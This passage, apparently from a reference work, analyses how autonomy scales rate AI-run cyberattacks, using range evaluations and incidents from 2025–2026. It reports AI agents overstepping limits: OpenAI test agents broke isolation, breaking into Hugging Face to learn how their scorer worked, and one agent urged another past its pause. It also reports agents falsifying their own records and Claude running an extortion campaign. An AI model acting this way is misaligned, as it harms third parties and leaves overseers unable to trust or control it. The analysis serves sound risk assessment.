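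Step counts and completion rates can give very different impressions. In April 2026, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of an attack's 32 steps (69%) over ten attempts and finished the whole attack three times (30%). The seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps.

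The step count mainly measures where the model first got stuck, not how many of the 32 steps it can do. The steps follow one another, so a model that stops after 18 never gets to try most of the later ones. It might have managed the rest if someone had helped it past the nineteenth.

Scores also depend on how much computing the evaluators allow. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It finds that each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same amount to the score, with no sign of a plateau. AISI later allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and still expected a higher limit to improve results.

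| Range | Model | Attacks completed | Budget or typical cost | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | None |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | None |
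| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful runs | Automated only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Median $429 per success | Automated only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median $168 per success, with 73.1 million tokens | Automated only |

The two versions of Mythos Preview had different success rates, so a rating has to include the version as well as the model.

### The Zero Energy result

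The last three rows of the table come from a much harder test, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI planted no route through it, so the models had to find weaknesses its designers had not intended. AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

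*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network whose protections include separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine that detects attacks automatically. The models received one objective, to gain administrative control of the research domain, and no other guidance. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and wrote or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

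GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still starts at about 74%.

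A range without a planted route has no fixed list of steps for evaluators to count, so the published results record runs only as solved or failed. This makes Zero Energy a more realistic test than The Last Ones but a less graded one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and evaluators can't tell from that result alone whether it came close to succeeding or had barely started. AISI could measure some partial progress by setting milestones that don't depend on the route, such as control of each domain.

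Even a perfect score covers only part of an operation. A fault in Zero Energy's network settings let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login details but in effect began with a foothold. The test ended when they gained administrative control, before any search for valuable files or attempt to steal them. In the invented operation, a test that covered only movement through the network would include a quarter of the actions and labour and two of the ten consequential decisions.

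According to Thesis9, AISI still treats the result as evidence that the models meet one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level, the ability to invent a way of attacking a well-protected target and see the attack through from start to finish. The result is strong evidence for the difficult middle of such an attack but weaker evidence for its beginning and end. AISI plans to strengthen the evidence by separately testing entry from outside and movement from an existing foothold.

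### Defenders, targets and hints

Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, and no human or AI responded when its software detected something, so a model that set off alarms for 15 hours could still pass. Zorz also notes that AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections for technical reasons and that the systems lacked the latest security updates. But the simulated company was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, so it offered fewer ways in than most real networks. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do, which is reasonable for their skill at breaking into systems but not for their ability to stay hidden.

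Range scores also leave out the choice of target. Evaluators pick the network and state the goal, so a model could score 100% on every range without ever judging which company is worth attacking, which data would sell or whether a victim would pay. In the 2025 campaign, people chose the targets. Evaluators could in principle test this choice by giving an agent several simulated companies and a general aim, then recording which one it attacked and why.

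The most useful missing measurement is how much help a model needs when it gets stuck. AISI notes that a person steering the agent could improve the results, but it did not test how much the models would help a human attacker. Evaluators could measure the help needed by giving a stuck model one hint at a time and counting the hints it needs to finish. Thesis9 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and a count of hints would show how close it came.

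## How would the scales rate real attacks?

Evaluators on a test range decide how much help a model gets, but investigators of a real attack have to work out who chose the victim, who decided what to do next and who approved the most serious actions. Most of the scales depend on at least one of those facts. Four attacks from 2025 and 2026 involved very different amounts of human direction, and enough is public about each to attempt a rating.

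### One criminal and 17 victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who in about a month used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid a ransom, usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

The operator wrote Claude a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods and a system for ranking targets. Anthropic describes the file as only a guide. In its account, Claude decided how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands, and it studied the victims' finances to work out how much to ask for.

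Claude and the operator seem to have shared the choice of victims. Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points, and the operator's ranking system influenced which ones were pursued. Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic but doesn't say who made the final choice in any of the 17 cases.

There is even less evidence about approvals. In a sample summary in the report, the operator had "disabled confirmations", presumably the requests for permission that Claude Code makes before acting. But Anthropic labels the sample as simulated, so it may not describe the real settings. Anthropic also describes Claude's role inconsistently. In its conclusions, it credits the AI with strategic decisions about targeting, but in its account of the live break-ins, it describes Claude as "providing guidance", which sounds more like an adviser to someone at the keyboard.

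The espionage campaign of the same year is easier to place on the scales. People chose the targets and, as IAPS notes, reviewed the agent's findings and approved its further actions.

### The break-in that nobody ordered

OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data, without anyone at the company choosing it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on those tasks found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They then began looking for solutions on outside services, including Hugging Face.

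Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

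The agents directed one another. One sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

OpenAI describes an exchange in which one agent was going to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that it shouldn't, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles an approval gate, but no human was involved.

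Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Staff discovered the activity through a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in. OpenAI had set the test tasks and reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation, but it describes the dangerous actions as ones "that no human directed".

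### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group announced in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that AI agents' role in attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". Its main evidence was a system it named exploit_agent, which investigators found on an exposed server. The system studies security fixes for popular web software and attacks sites that have not yet installed them. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe AI ran every stage of the intrusion in this attack without human involvement.

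People had set the system up. One of its configuration files had a comment in Russian showing where to enter the keys for AI services. The same server held data stolen from victims, which suggested that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A person may have picked those sites, or the system may have found them because they ran unpatched software.

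The server held separate scripts for tasks that follow a break-in, such as exploring a victim's network, but neither Otto nor Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, establishes whether exploit_agent or a person ran them. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

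| Attack | Who chose the victims | Who decided the next step | Who approved serious actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | The operator and Claude, in unknown proportions | Mostly Claude, following a written guide | Unknown |
| Espionage, 2025 | People | Mostly Claude, between approval points | People |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents | AI agents | No person |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Unknown | The system, perhaps by rules its developer wrote | Nobody during the break-in, unknown afterwards |

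### The ratings

The ratings below are this reference's own interpretation of those facts, and the scales' designers might rate some attacks differently. Each rating is an operational level, not a capability level.

| Attack | Mayoral-Vilches's table (0–5) | COAST (CL0–CL5) | Sophos's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 3 | CL4 or CL5 | AI-orchestrated |
| Espionage | 3 | CL3 or CL4 | AI-orchestrated |
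| Hugging Face | 3 | CL5, but outside any scope a person set | No good fit |
| exploit_agent | 3, or no level | CL2 or CL5 | AI-orchestrated |

All four attacks can be rated Level 3 in Mayoral-Vilches's table, which is based on the number of stages the AI carries out. In each attack, the AI arguably planned, scanned and exploited, but it did not repair the victim's systems, which Level 4 requires. Investigators could agree on this rating fairly easily because it requires little evidence about approvals. But an attack in which spies approved each new phase gets the same rating as one in which nobody was supervising the 700 agents.

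For exploit_agent, even the rating of 3 is uncertain. If its developer fixed the sequence of steps in advance, the system scans and exploits without planning. The table has no level for that, because every system in it that can scan can also plan.

The COAST ratings vary more. The extortion campaign could rate higher than the espionage campaign, even though a lone criminal ran the extortion and a state-sponsored group ran the espionage. Claude wrote new malware for the extortionist, which rules out CL3 if Claude was also choosing the steps. The rating would then be CL4 if the operator approved the serious actions and CL5 if not. In the espionage campaign, people did approve the serious actions, so it cannot be CL5. It would be CL4 if Claude wrote new tools for attacking the targets and CL3 if it used tools its operators supplied.

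Exploit_agent has the widest gap between possible ratings, CL2 and CL5, depending on whether a person wrote the rules that link its steps. According to Otto, it compares two versions of a program, infers the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it, then waits for the next fix. If a developer wrote that loop in advance and used AI models only within each step, the system is CL2. If the models decide what to try when an exploit fails, or which site to attack next, the system is CL5 because it reasons about how to reach its goal and needs nobody's approval.

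CL3 and CL4 are unlikely either way, because both require a person to approve high-impact actions. An attacker could therefore move a system from CL2 to CL5 with one software change that lets a model choose the next step.

Of the scales, Sophos's distinguishes least between the three attacks that had a human attacker. All three count as AI-orchestrated, and the extortion campaign also counts as AI-generated because Claude wrote the ransom notes. The shared label indicates that defenders faced a fast attacker, but it leaves out the approvals that set the spies apart from the other two attackers.

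### Evidence that investigators rarely have

The COAST ratings depend heavily on who approved the serious actions and whether a person had written the rules. How much investigators can learn about these facts depends on the evidence available to them.

An AI company sees the requests that reach its model, and in the espionage campaign these were enough for Anthropic to infer where people had stepped in. It published no such inference for the extortion campaign, perhaps because it could not make one. Someone who finds an attacker's server can examine the software, which is good evidence of its capability level. The operational level is harder to establish, because an operator can run a fully automatic system one step at a time. Google concluded that attackers had used such tools unattended. The stolen data on the server is consistent with that, but it could also have come from the other scripts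 stored there.

The developer of the agents has the best evidence. For the Hugging Face break-in, METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Even so, the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the activity. Some of the attacking agents had also learned to falsify their records. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

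Few investigations will have records like these. Mayoral-Vilches wants companies that advertise autonomous tools to publish complete, reproducible logs, including the agents' reasoning. Securify warns that a system's reasoning is lost without explicit logging. Criminals have good reason to delete such logs, though vendors might agree to keep them.

The four attacks suggest that missing evidence is a problem for the top level as well as for the middle levels, which are defined by partial human involvement. To rate an attack CL5, an investigator has to show that nobody approved anything important, and a lack of evidence for approvals doesn't prove that there were none. OpenAI could rule out approvals in the Hugging Face attack because it employed everyone who might have given one. For most attacks, the evidence would support only a range, such as "CL4 or CL5, approvals unknown".

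### When no person sets the goal

The Hugging Face break-in shows a different weakness at the top of the scales. CL5 and Sophos's highest category both assume that a person has set the goal. OpenAI's staff gave each agent a goal, but that goal was to solve a puzzle in an isolated environment, not to attack another company.

A defender of COAST could reply that the agents were still pursuing the assigned goal, but by means OpenAI had not authorised. Similarly, if a penetration-testing agent strayed from its client's network into a neighbour's, its operator would call it a CL5 tool that had broken its limits. METR's finding that the attack grew out of attempts to get a passing score gives this reply some support.

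But some agents had drifted further. OpenAI found that they had stopped reasoning about what would help with their own task and begun collecting access, credentials and information for the group. One noted in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from the original exploit challenge. METR found others running experiments for the group even though this risked failing their own tasks. A scale that assumes an agent is pursuing a human's goal can't describe these agents properly.

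COAST would also give the same rating to the test that OpenAI intended and the incident that followed. An agent that solved its puzzle inside the isolated environment, with no approvals, would be CL5, and so would an agent that helped break into Hugging Face.

The scale by Saito and colleagues, which rates how much a person specifies at launch, gives an even stranger result. The evaluators had specified both the software to attack and the vulnerability to use, so their instructions would be about Level 2 of 5, even though this was the only one of the four attacks in which the AI chose a victim that no person had wanted it to attack. The rating is low because the scale measures what the person delegated, and the agents' choice of victim went beyond that.

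The veto rule in Mayoral-Vilches's scale has a related problem, because it counts the power to intervene as human control even when nobody is in a position to use it. OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation at any time, and began to do so on 19 July. Under the rule, that power would be enough to keep the agents below Level 5. But for more than a week nobody used it to stop the attack, because nobody knew the attack was happening.

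In such cases, investigators could separately record whether a person had to approve serious actions and whether the AI kept to the goal and scope it was given. They would then rate the intended test "CL5, within scope" and the break-in "CL5, outside scope". Recording scope would add little for most criminal attacks, where the operator would accept almost any victim, but it would distinguish misuse from loss of control.

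### Was Google's attack the first?

In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment of the evidence, stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack. The two 2025 campaigns did not contradict this, since a person took part in both. Nine months later Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) seemed to announce such an attack.

The two statements probably refer to different things. Otto's article describes an end-to-end attack, but it quotes a narrower statement from Google, that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with no human in the loop. A system that combines these two component skills without supervision is new and worrying, but Google's statement doesn't include choosing the victims, exploring their networks or taking their data.

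Google also writes "autonomous" in one place and "automate" in another. Under a distinction Mayoral-Vilches takes from robotics, a fixed loop that runs unattended is automated, not autonomous, however capable the models inside it are. The *International AI Safety Report* discussed autonomous attacks, so rating exploit_agent CL2 would not contradict the report, but rating it CL5 might.

Even so, Google's findings changed during the autumn. Riley notes that the September edition of Google's tracker had found no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. The same group was looking for the same kind of system two months later, so a change of definition is an unlikely explanation. The November edition also distinguishes exploit_agent from tools that automated only separate steps of an intrusion, such as one that attackers used against the American aerospace industry. Google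 has a commercial reason to stress the danger, since its announcement promotes its own AI security product, but the distinction suggests that its analysts did not apply the label to everything they found.

The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence that the statement from early 2026 is out of date. AI agents chose the victim, broke in, spread through its systems and took some private data, all without human direction. This happened in July, four months before Google's announcement. Google's "first" covers only threat actors, meaning people who attack on purpose, and OpenAI was not one. Otto mentions the break-in separately and adds that it did not appear to be aimed at specific targets. So the first publicly known attack that AI ran from start to finish was probably an accident, and it is unclear whether exploit_agent was the first by criminals.

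### Would two raters agree?

Some ratings are ranges because facts are missing. If Anthropic published the extortionist's settings, most raters would probably choose CL4 or CL5. More evidence might not settle the rating of exploit_agent, because two people could read its entire source code and still disagree about whether a fixed loop around an AI model counts as rules that a person wrote.

Finding out how common such disagreements are requires giving several people the same case files and comparing their ratings. Mayoral-Vilches reports no such test of his levels, and neither does Securify in introducing COAST. COAST also lacks independent verification, but that would not replace such a test, because an auditor can confirm that a vendor followed the rules only if different people applying the rules reach the same answer.

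A test would need to allow for agreement by luck, especially if most attacks fall at one level. The usual statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each level. A kappa of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce.

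Suppose two raters each review 50 attacks and decide whether each one is CL5. Each rates 10 of them CL5, and they agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. Two people who each picked 10 attacks at random would agree on 68% on average, because most of the attacks would be below CL5 for both. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Of the 15 attacks that at least one of the raters rated CL5, they agree on only 5.

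For the full six levels, a weighted version of kappa would treat a disagreement between CL4 and CL5 as less serious than one between CL2 and CL5. The usual weights may overstate the difference between distant levels, since a small change to exploit_agent's software could move it from one such level to another. Researchers would learn more by also asking each rater the three underlying questions, about the victim, the next step and the approvals. If raters agreed on those answers but not on the level, the definitions would need rewriting, whereas disagreement on the answers would point to a problem with the evidence.

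## Does a higher autonomy level mean a greater danger?

Two raters could agree perfectly on an attack's autonomy level and still have little idea how dangerous the attack was. One rough way to estimate danger is to multiply three quantities:

expected harm = number of operations × chance of success × damage per success

Autonomy mainly affects the number of operations, because an attacker who doesn't have to direct every step can run more of them. Component skills mainly affect the other two quantities. A model that writes better exploits can get into better-protected networks, which often hold more valuable data.

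### More attacks with the same people

Skilled hackers are scarce, and the case for treating autonomy as a danger starts there. Suppose an operation takes L hours of expert labour and an attacker has T hours available. Without AI, the attacker can run T/L operations. If an AI system does a share s of the labour, each operation takes only (1 − s)L hours of the attacker's time, so the number rises to T/((1 − s)L). Dividing the second figure by the first gives a multiplier:

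operations per operator, relative to no AI = 1 / (1 − s)

If AI does 80% of the work in an operation, one operator can run 5 times as many operations as before. At 90%, the operator can run 10 times as many, and at 99%, 100 times as many.

Equal increases in AI's share of the work therefore produce very unequal increases in scale. Going from 10% to 20% raises the multiplier from 1.11 to 1.25, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. The multiplier doubles each time the work left for people halves. Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign is consistent with anything from a fivefold to a tenfold increase.

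The formula includes human time as the only limit on attackers. They also need computing power, servers, access to a model and victims worth attacking. A gang that can afford to run an AI for only 20 operations will not run 100, however little human work each one requires. The formula also counts all human hours as interchangeable, so it overstates the gain when the remaining work needs a rare expert.

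It also assumes that the AI creates no new work for people. In the espionage campaign, the operators had to check Claude's findings because Claude had invented some of them. If people spend c hours checking each hour's worth of AI labour, the multiplier falls to 1 / (1 − s + cs). The last column below uses c = 0.1, or six minutes of checking per hour.

| AI's share of the labour | Multiplier with no checking | Multiplier with checking |
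|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | No limit | 10 |

With that much checking, the multiplier can't exceed 10 even if the AI does all the original work. If the AI does 99% of that work, making it reliable enough to need only a tenth as much checking would raise the multiplier from about 9 to about 50. The labour argument therefore depends partly on the AI's skill, because people can leave it alone only if its work is good enough.

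The formula also counts operations, while attackers care about break-ins. Going from 90% to 99% autonomy allows ten times as many operations, but if removing the person cuts the success rate by more than a factor of ten, the attacker achieves fewer break-ins.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a real case from Google's research in which attackers used AI agents to compromise a cloud resource, then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours. This is good evidence of speed but weaker evidence for the multiplier, which depends on how many hours people put in.

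Autonomy also adds a danger unrelated to scale, because without an approval gate, no one may get the chance to stop an attack that nobody wanted. A person who had to approve each serious action could have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. The autonomy level is closely tied to the danger of such accidents. An approval gate doesn't protect a criminal's victims in this way, because the criminal who controls it wants the attack to succeed.

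### Anthropic's risk score

The largest published attempt to find out what distinguishes dangerous AI-assisted attackers is the June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done, extracted the attack techniques from the summary and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

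| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | The attacker's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection, plus other intelligence |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface was |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Agentic coding tools such as Claude Code, and interfaces that let other programs call the model, score highest on "vulnerability" because they can automate actions. The term doesn't refer to software flaws here.

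Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add the factors instead because they also want to catch cases where one is missing. A novice with no malicious intent might accidentally produce an exploit that spreads by itself, or a criminal might have working malware but no known victim yet. Multiplication would score both cases as zero. The disadvantage of adding is that the score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack is likely to succeed.

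Technical skill was a poor guide to the score. Skill is one component of the score, and its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28. The correlation between the score and the number of techniques an account used was 0.27. Each correlation corresponds to only 7–8% of the variation between accounts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least-skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Using many techniques once suggested an experienced team, but now it may only mean that someone has access to a capable model.

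The espionage group received the maximum score of 100 despite using an ordinary range of techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to how the group's AI linked those techniques. Anthropic goes further and describes the software attackers build around a model as a more durable sign of high risk than the techniques they use. If that is right, autonomy should be a better guide to danger than the traditional signs.

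### Does the study support that conclusion?

The study provides only weak evidence that a higher autonomy level means greater danger. Part of the link between autonomy and risk comes from the scoring method, which awards points for the model's contribution and for interfaces that can automate actions. Even the points for impact cover only consequences attributable to the AI. A hacker who did great damage with a little help from Claude could therefore score lower than one who did less damage but relied on Claude throughout. The score is better understood as a measure of how much the AI contributed to a worrying case.

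Guru and colleagues removed skill from the total before testing its correlation with risk, but they couldn't run an equivalent test on orchestration because ATT&CK has no entry for it. The claim about orchestration rests largely on the espionage group. Besides using agents, that group was unusual in being state-sponsored and breaking into government and critical infrastructure targets. A score of 100 also requires full marks for threat and impact, so up to 65 of those points came from outside the part that covers the model and its interface. With one case, nobody can tell how much of the danger came from orchestration.

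The espionage group wasn't especially autonomous by COAST's standards either. It would rate CL3 or CL4 because people approved its serious actions, while the lone extortionist of the same year might rate CL5. Yet Guru and colleagues call the espionage group the highest-risk actor they have observed. The comparison suggests that who the attackers are and what they want can matter more than a difference in autonomy level.

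The choice of accounts limits the other findings too. Anthropic could study only attackers it caught, and included only those whose activity it could describe in enough detail. Skilled attackers who hid their purpose or used another company's model are missing. If they are also unusually dangerous, the true correlation between skill and danger is stronger than 0.28. Claude graded technical skill from users' prompts and tool use, and errors in those grades would also tend to weaken the measured correlation.

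The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues link the rise to attackers using AI more often inside networks they have already entered, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

The clearest marker of high risk was the use of Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a network. The 54 accounts that used it this way had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This finding does not establish how much the AI did on its own, because an attacker can get help with lateral movement from an agent that acts alone or from a chatbot that suggests one command at a time. The type of interface made no statistically detectable difference to risk, even though the scoring adds points for agentic tools.

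A better study would give each account a separate autonomy rating and compare it with harm measured without reference to AI, such as money lost or the number of organisations breached. Until someone runs such a study, the labour formula gives a better reason to worry about autonomy than Anthropic's data does.

### Dangerous skills in human hands

Securify warns against treating COAST as a measure of risk. A person who runs a destructive command by hand is working at CL0 but could cause a catastrophe, and a skilled tester at CL1 may find critical flaws that a CL5 system misses.

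Suppose an AI system finds zero-days for human hackers and does 20% of the labour in an operation, while people do the rest and make every decision. The labour formula gives a multiplier of only 1.25. But if the system's exploits raise the chance of getting into a well-defended network from 5% to 50%, the team can expect 12.5 times as many break-ins. A system that did 90% of the labour without improving the success rate would give them only 10 times as many. The first system would rate lower on any scale based on the AI's share of the operation, yet it would help the attackers more.

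Attackers have started to use AI in this way. In May 2026, Google reported that attackers were using AI to exploit vulnerabilities, and described what it believes was the first zero-day exploit that attackers had developed with AI. The attackers planned to use it in a wide-scale attack, which Google may have prevented by discovering the exploit first.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, gives broader figures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, half of the flaws that AI had probably discovered allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk, compared with 28% of the rest. Only about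 3% of either group was above medium risk, so AI-found flaws were more serious on average but no more likely to be among the worst. Google thinks the difference largely reflects researchers' choice of targets for their agents, which are often critical infrastructure.

One flaw in the data shows how a discovery can lead to attacks. Working without human direction, an agent from Hacktron AI found it in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more had joined within a week. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the attackers then raised their privileges, stole data and installed more malware.

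Hacktron's agent would rate highly on autonomy as a bug-finding tool, but it took no part in those attacks. The attackers might have done the same with a flaw that a human researcher had reported. The case is good evidence that a single discovery can be valuable to many attackers, but it doesn't show that discoveries by AI are especially harmful.

The average number of vulnerabilities exploited each month has risen from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Zero-days account for less than half of the increase, rising from eight a month to 11, with a jump to 22 in August. Exploited flaws that were already public therefore rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and identify the flaws they fix, which is another component skill. A human team can use that skill to prepare one careful intrusion, while exploit_agent, the system Google described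 in November, uses it to attack websites automatically.

Evidence of harm from AI-found flaws is still limited. Mascellino notes that Google calls their confirmed exploitation an early indicator rather than an established trend. Researchers and companies disclosed 10,740 vulnerabilities in August, several hundred times the number that attackers exploit in an average month, so finding flaws can't be the only bottleneck. AI's ability to find flaws is well established, however. OpenAI's Astra found and used two zero-days in a hardened browser engine during testing, and a state's hackers would hardly need Astra to run the rest of the operation.

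### Crude attacks at high levels

A fully automated attack can also be clumsy. Otto reports that tools such as exploit_agent sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. Such an attack may still work against a website whose owner is slow to install updates, but a well-monitored company would have a better chance of noticing the intruder and shutting it out.

AI-written exploits also vary widely in quality. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them. An agent that tried them all without human approval could rate CL5 and still break into very few systems.

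Malware can gain some autonomy without becoming noticeably more dangerous. LameHug, for example, took its commands from a language model, but CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that this did not make it meaningfully more effective or sophisticated.

Crude attacks can still cause many breaches if an agent tries them on enough targets. An agent that succeeds against 2% of 1,000 websites breaks into 20 of them, possibly with almost no work from the operator. At high levels of autonomy, a small improvement in skill can therefore matter a great deal. If the same agent's success rate rose to 4%, it would break into 20 more websites without extra work from the operator. Google expects more attackers to adopt such tools because they are easy to start using and to update with new exploits, and could operate on a massive scale.

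### The attacks that people still direct

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argues that the urgent problem is ordinary attacks that AI has made faster, cheaper and easier. Its article cites Microsoft data in which AI-written phishing emails were 4.5 times as likely to get a click as traditional ones. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by adversaries using AI in 2025 than in 2024, mostly with familiar methods. It expects moderately resourced groups to benefit most, because they know enough to check and use the AI's output but have lacked the staff to work as fast as larger organisations.

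In CSIS's main example of a breach, a single capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. The AI automated reconnaissance across hundreds of servers and sped up work on exploits, but the operator directed every stage, so the AI's share of the decisions would be low. Even so, CSIS judges that the operator could not have achieved as much without AI.

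North Korea's remote-worker scheme is even further from an autonomous attack. Its operatives use AI to create false identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and help with coding, so that one person can hold three or four jobs at Western companies at once. People still apply for the jobs, attend the interviews and do the work, but AI saves them labour in the way the multiplier describes. AI can reduce the work each job requires without making any of the important decisions, so even the argument about scale applies to some systems at low autonomy levels.

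CSIS also wrote that autonomous attacks "remain largely aspirational", but the Hugging Face break-in and exploit_agent have since made that description out of date. It doubted that attackers were using AI to produce zero-days at scale, so it doesn't support every worry about component skills. Its argument for paying attention to assisted attacks still holds despite both points, because later autonomous attacks don't change the losses the Mexican agencies suffered.

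Most of the priorities that CSIS recommends to defenders are useful against both a person with an AI assistant and an agent working alone. Faster patching, stronger identity checks and dividing a network into separate parts would hinder either attacker, so a defender can take those steps without knowing the attacker's autonomy level.

### What an autonomy scale can register

For the same system and targets, removing human approval usually increases the danger, as long as the success rate doesn't fall too far. Autonomy levels are much less useful for comparing different systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) treats "reliable and independent" AI and "expert" AI as separate degrees of progress. An AI system might work reliably on its own and still be too weak to threaten a well-defended company, while one that writes expert exploits might need a person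 to tell it what to attack.

COAST directly counts one component skill, the ability to write new tools that act on the target, which moves a system from CL3 to CL4. The level doesn't depend on how good those tools are. Mayoral-Vilches's table marks whether a system plans, scans or exploits by itself, but not how well, so an exploit that works only on a ten-year-old router gets the same mark as one that works on a fully patched browser.

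Rating each task separately doesn't solve this. An evaluator could rate Hacktron's agent at a high level for finding flaws, even though it played no part in the later attacks. But an agent that searched code all night without asking anyone for approval and found nothing would get the same rating. The rating would show how independently a system performs a task, but evaluators would need a separate measure of what it can achieve.

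Anyone who combined autonomy and skill into a single danger score would have to choose between adding and multiplying them, as Guru and colleagues had to. Neither method would help a defender decide what to prepare for. Suppose an evaluator rated both from 0 to 10. A system that finds excellent zero-days but does nothing else without instructions might get 0 for autonomy and 10 for skill. Multiplying would give it a score of 0, as if it posed no danger. Adding would give it 10, the same as a completely autonomous agent with no useful skill.

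Evaluators therefore need to measure skill separately from autonomy. The OC levels, which compare an AI with classes of human attacker, suit agents that run whole operations. For a skill that is only one part of an operation, evaluators could instead record the hardest kind of target the system succeeds against and how often it succeeds. Securify already writes COAST ratings as a string of three labels, and a skill rating could be a fourth. The entry "CL1, working exploits for fully patched browsers" would describe a system that does very little on its own but could still be extremely valuable to an intelligence agency.

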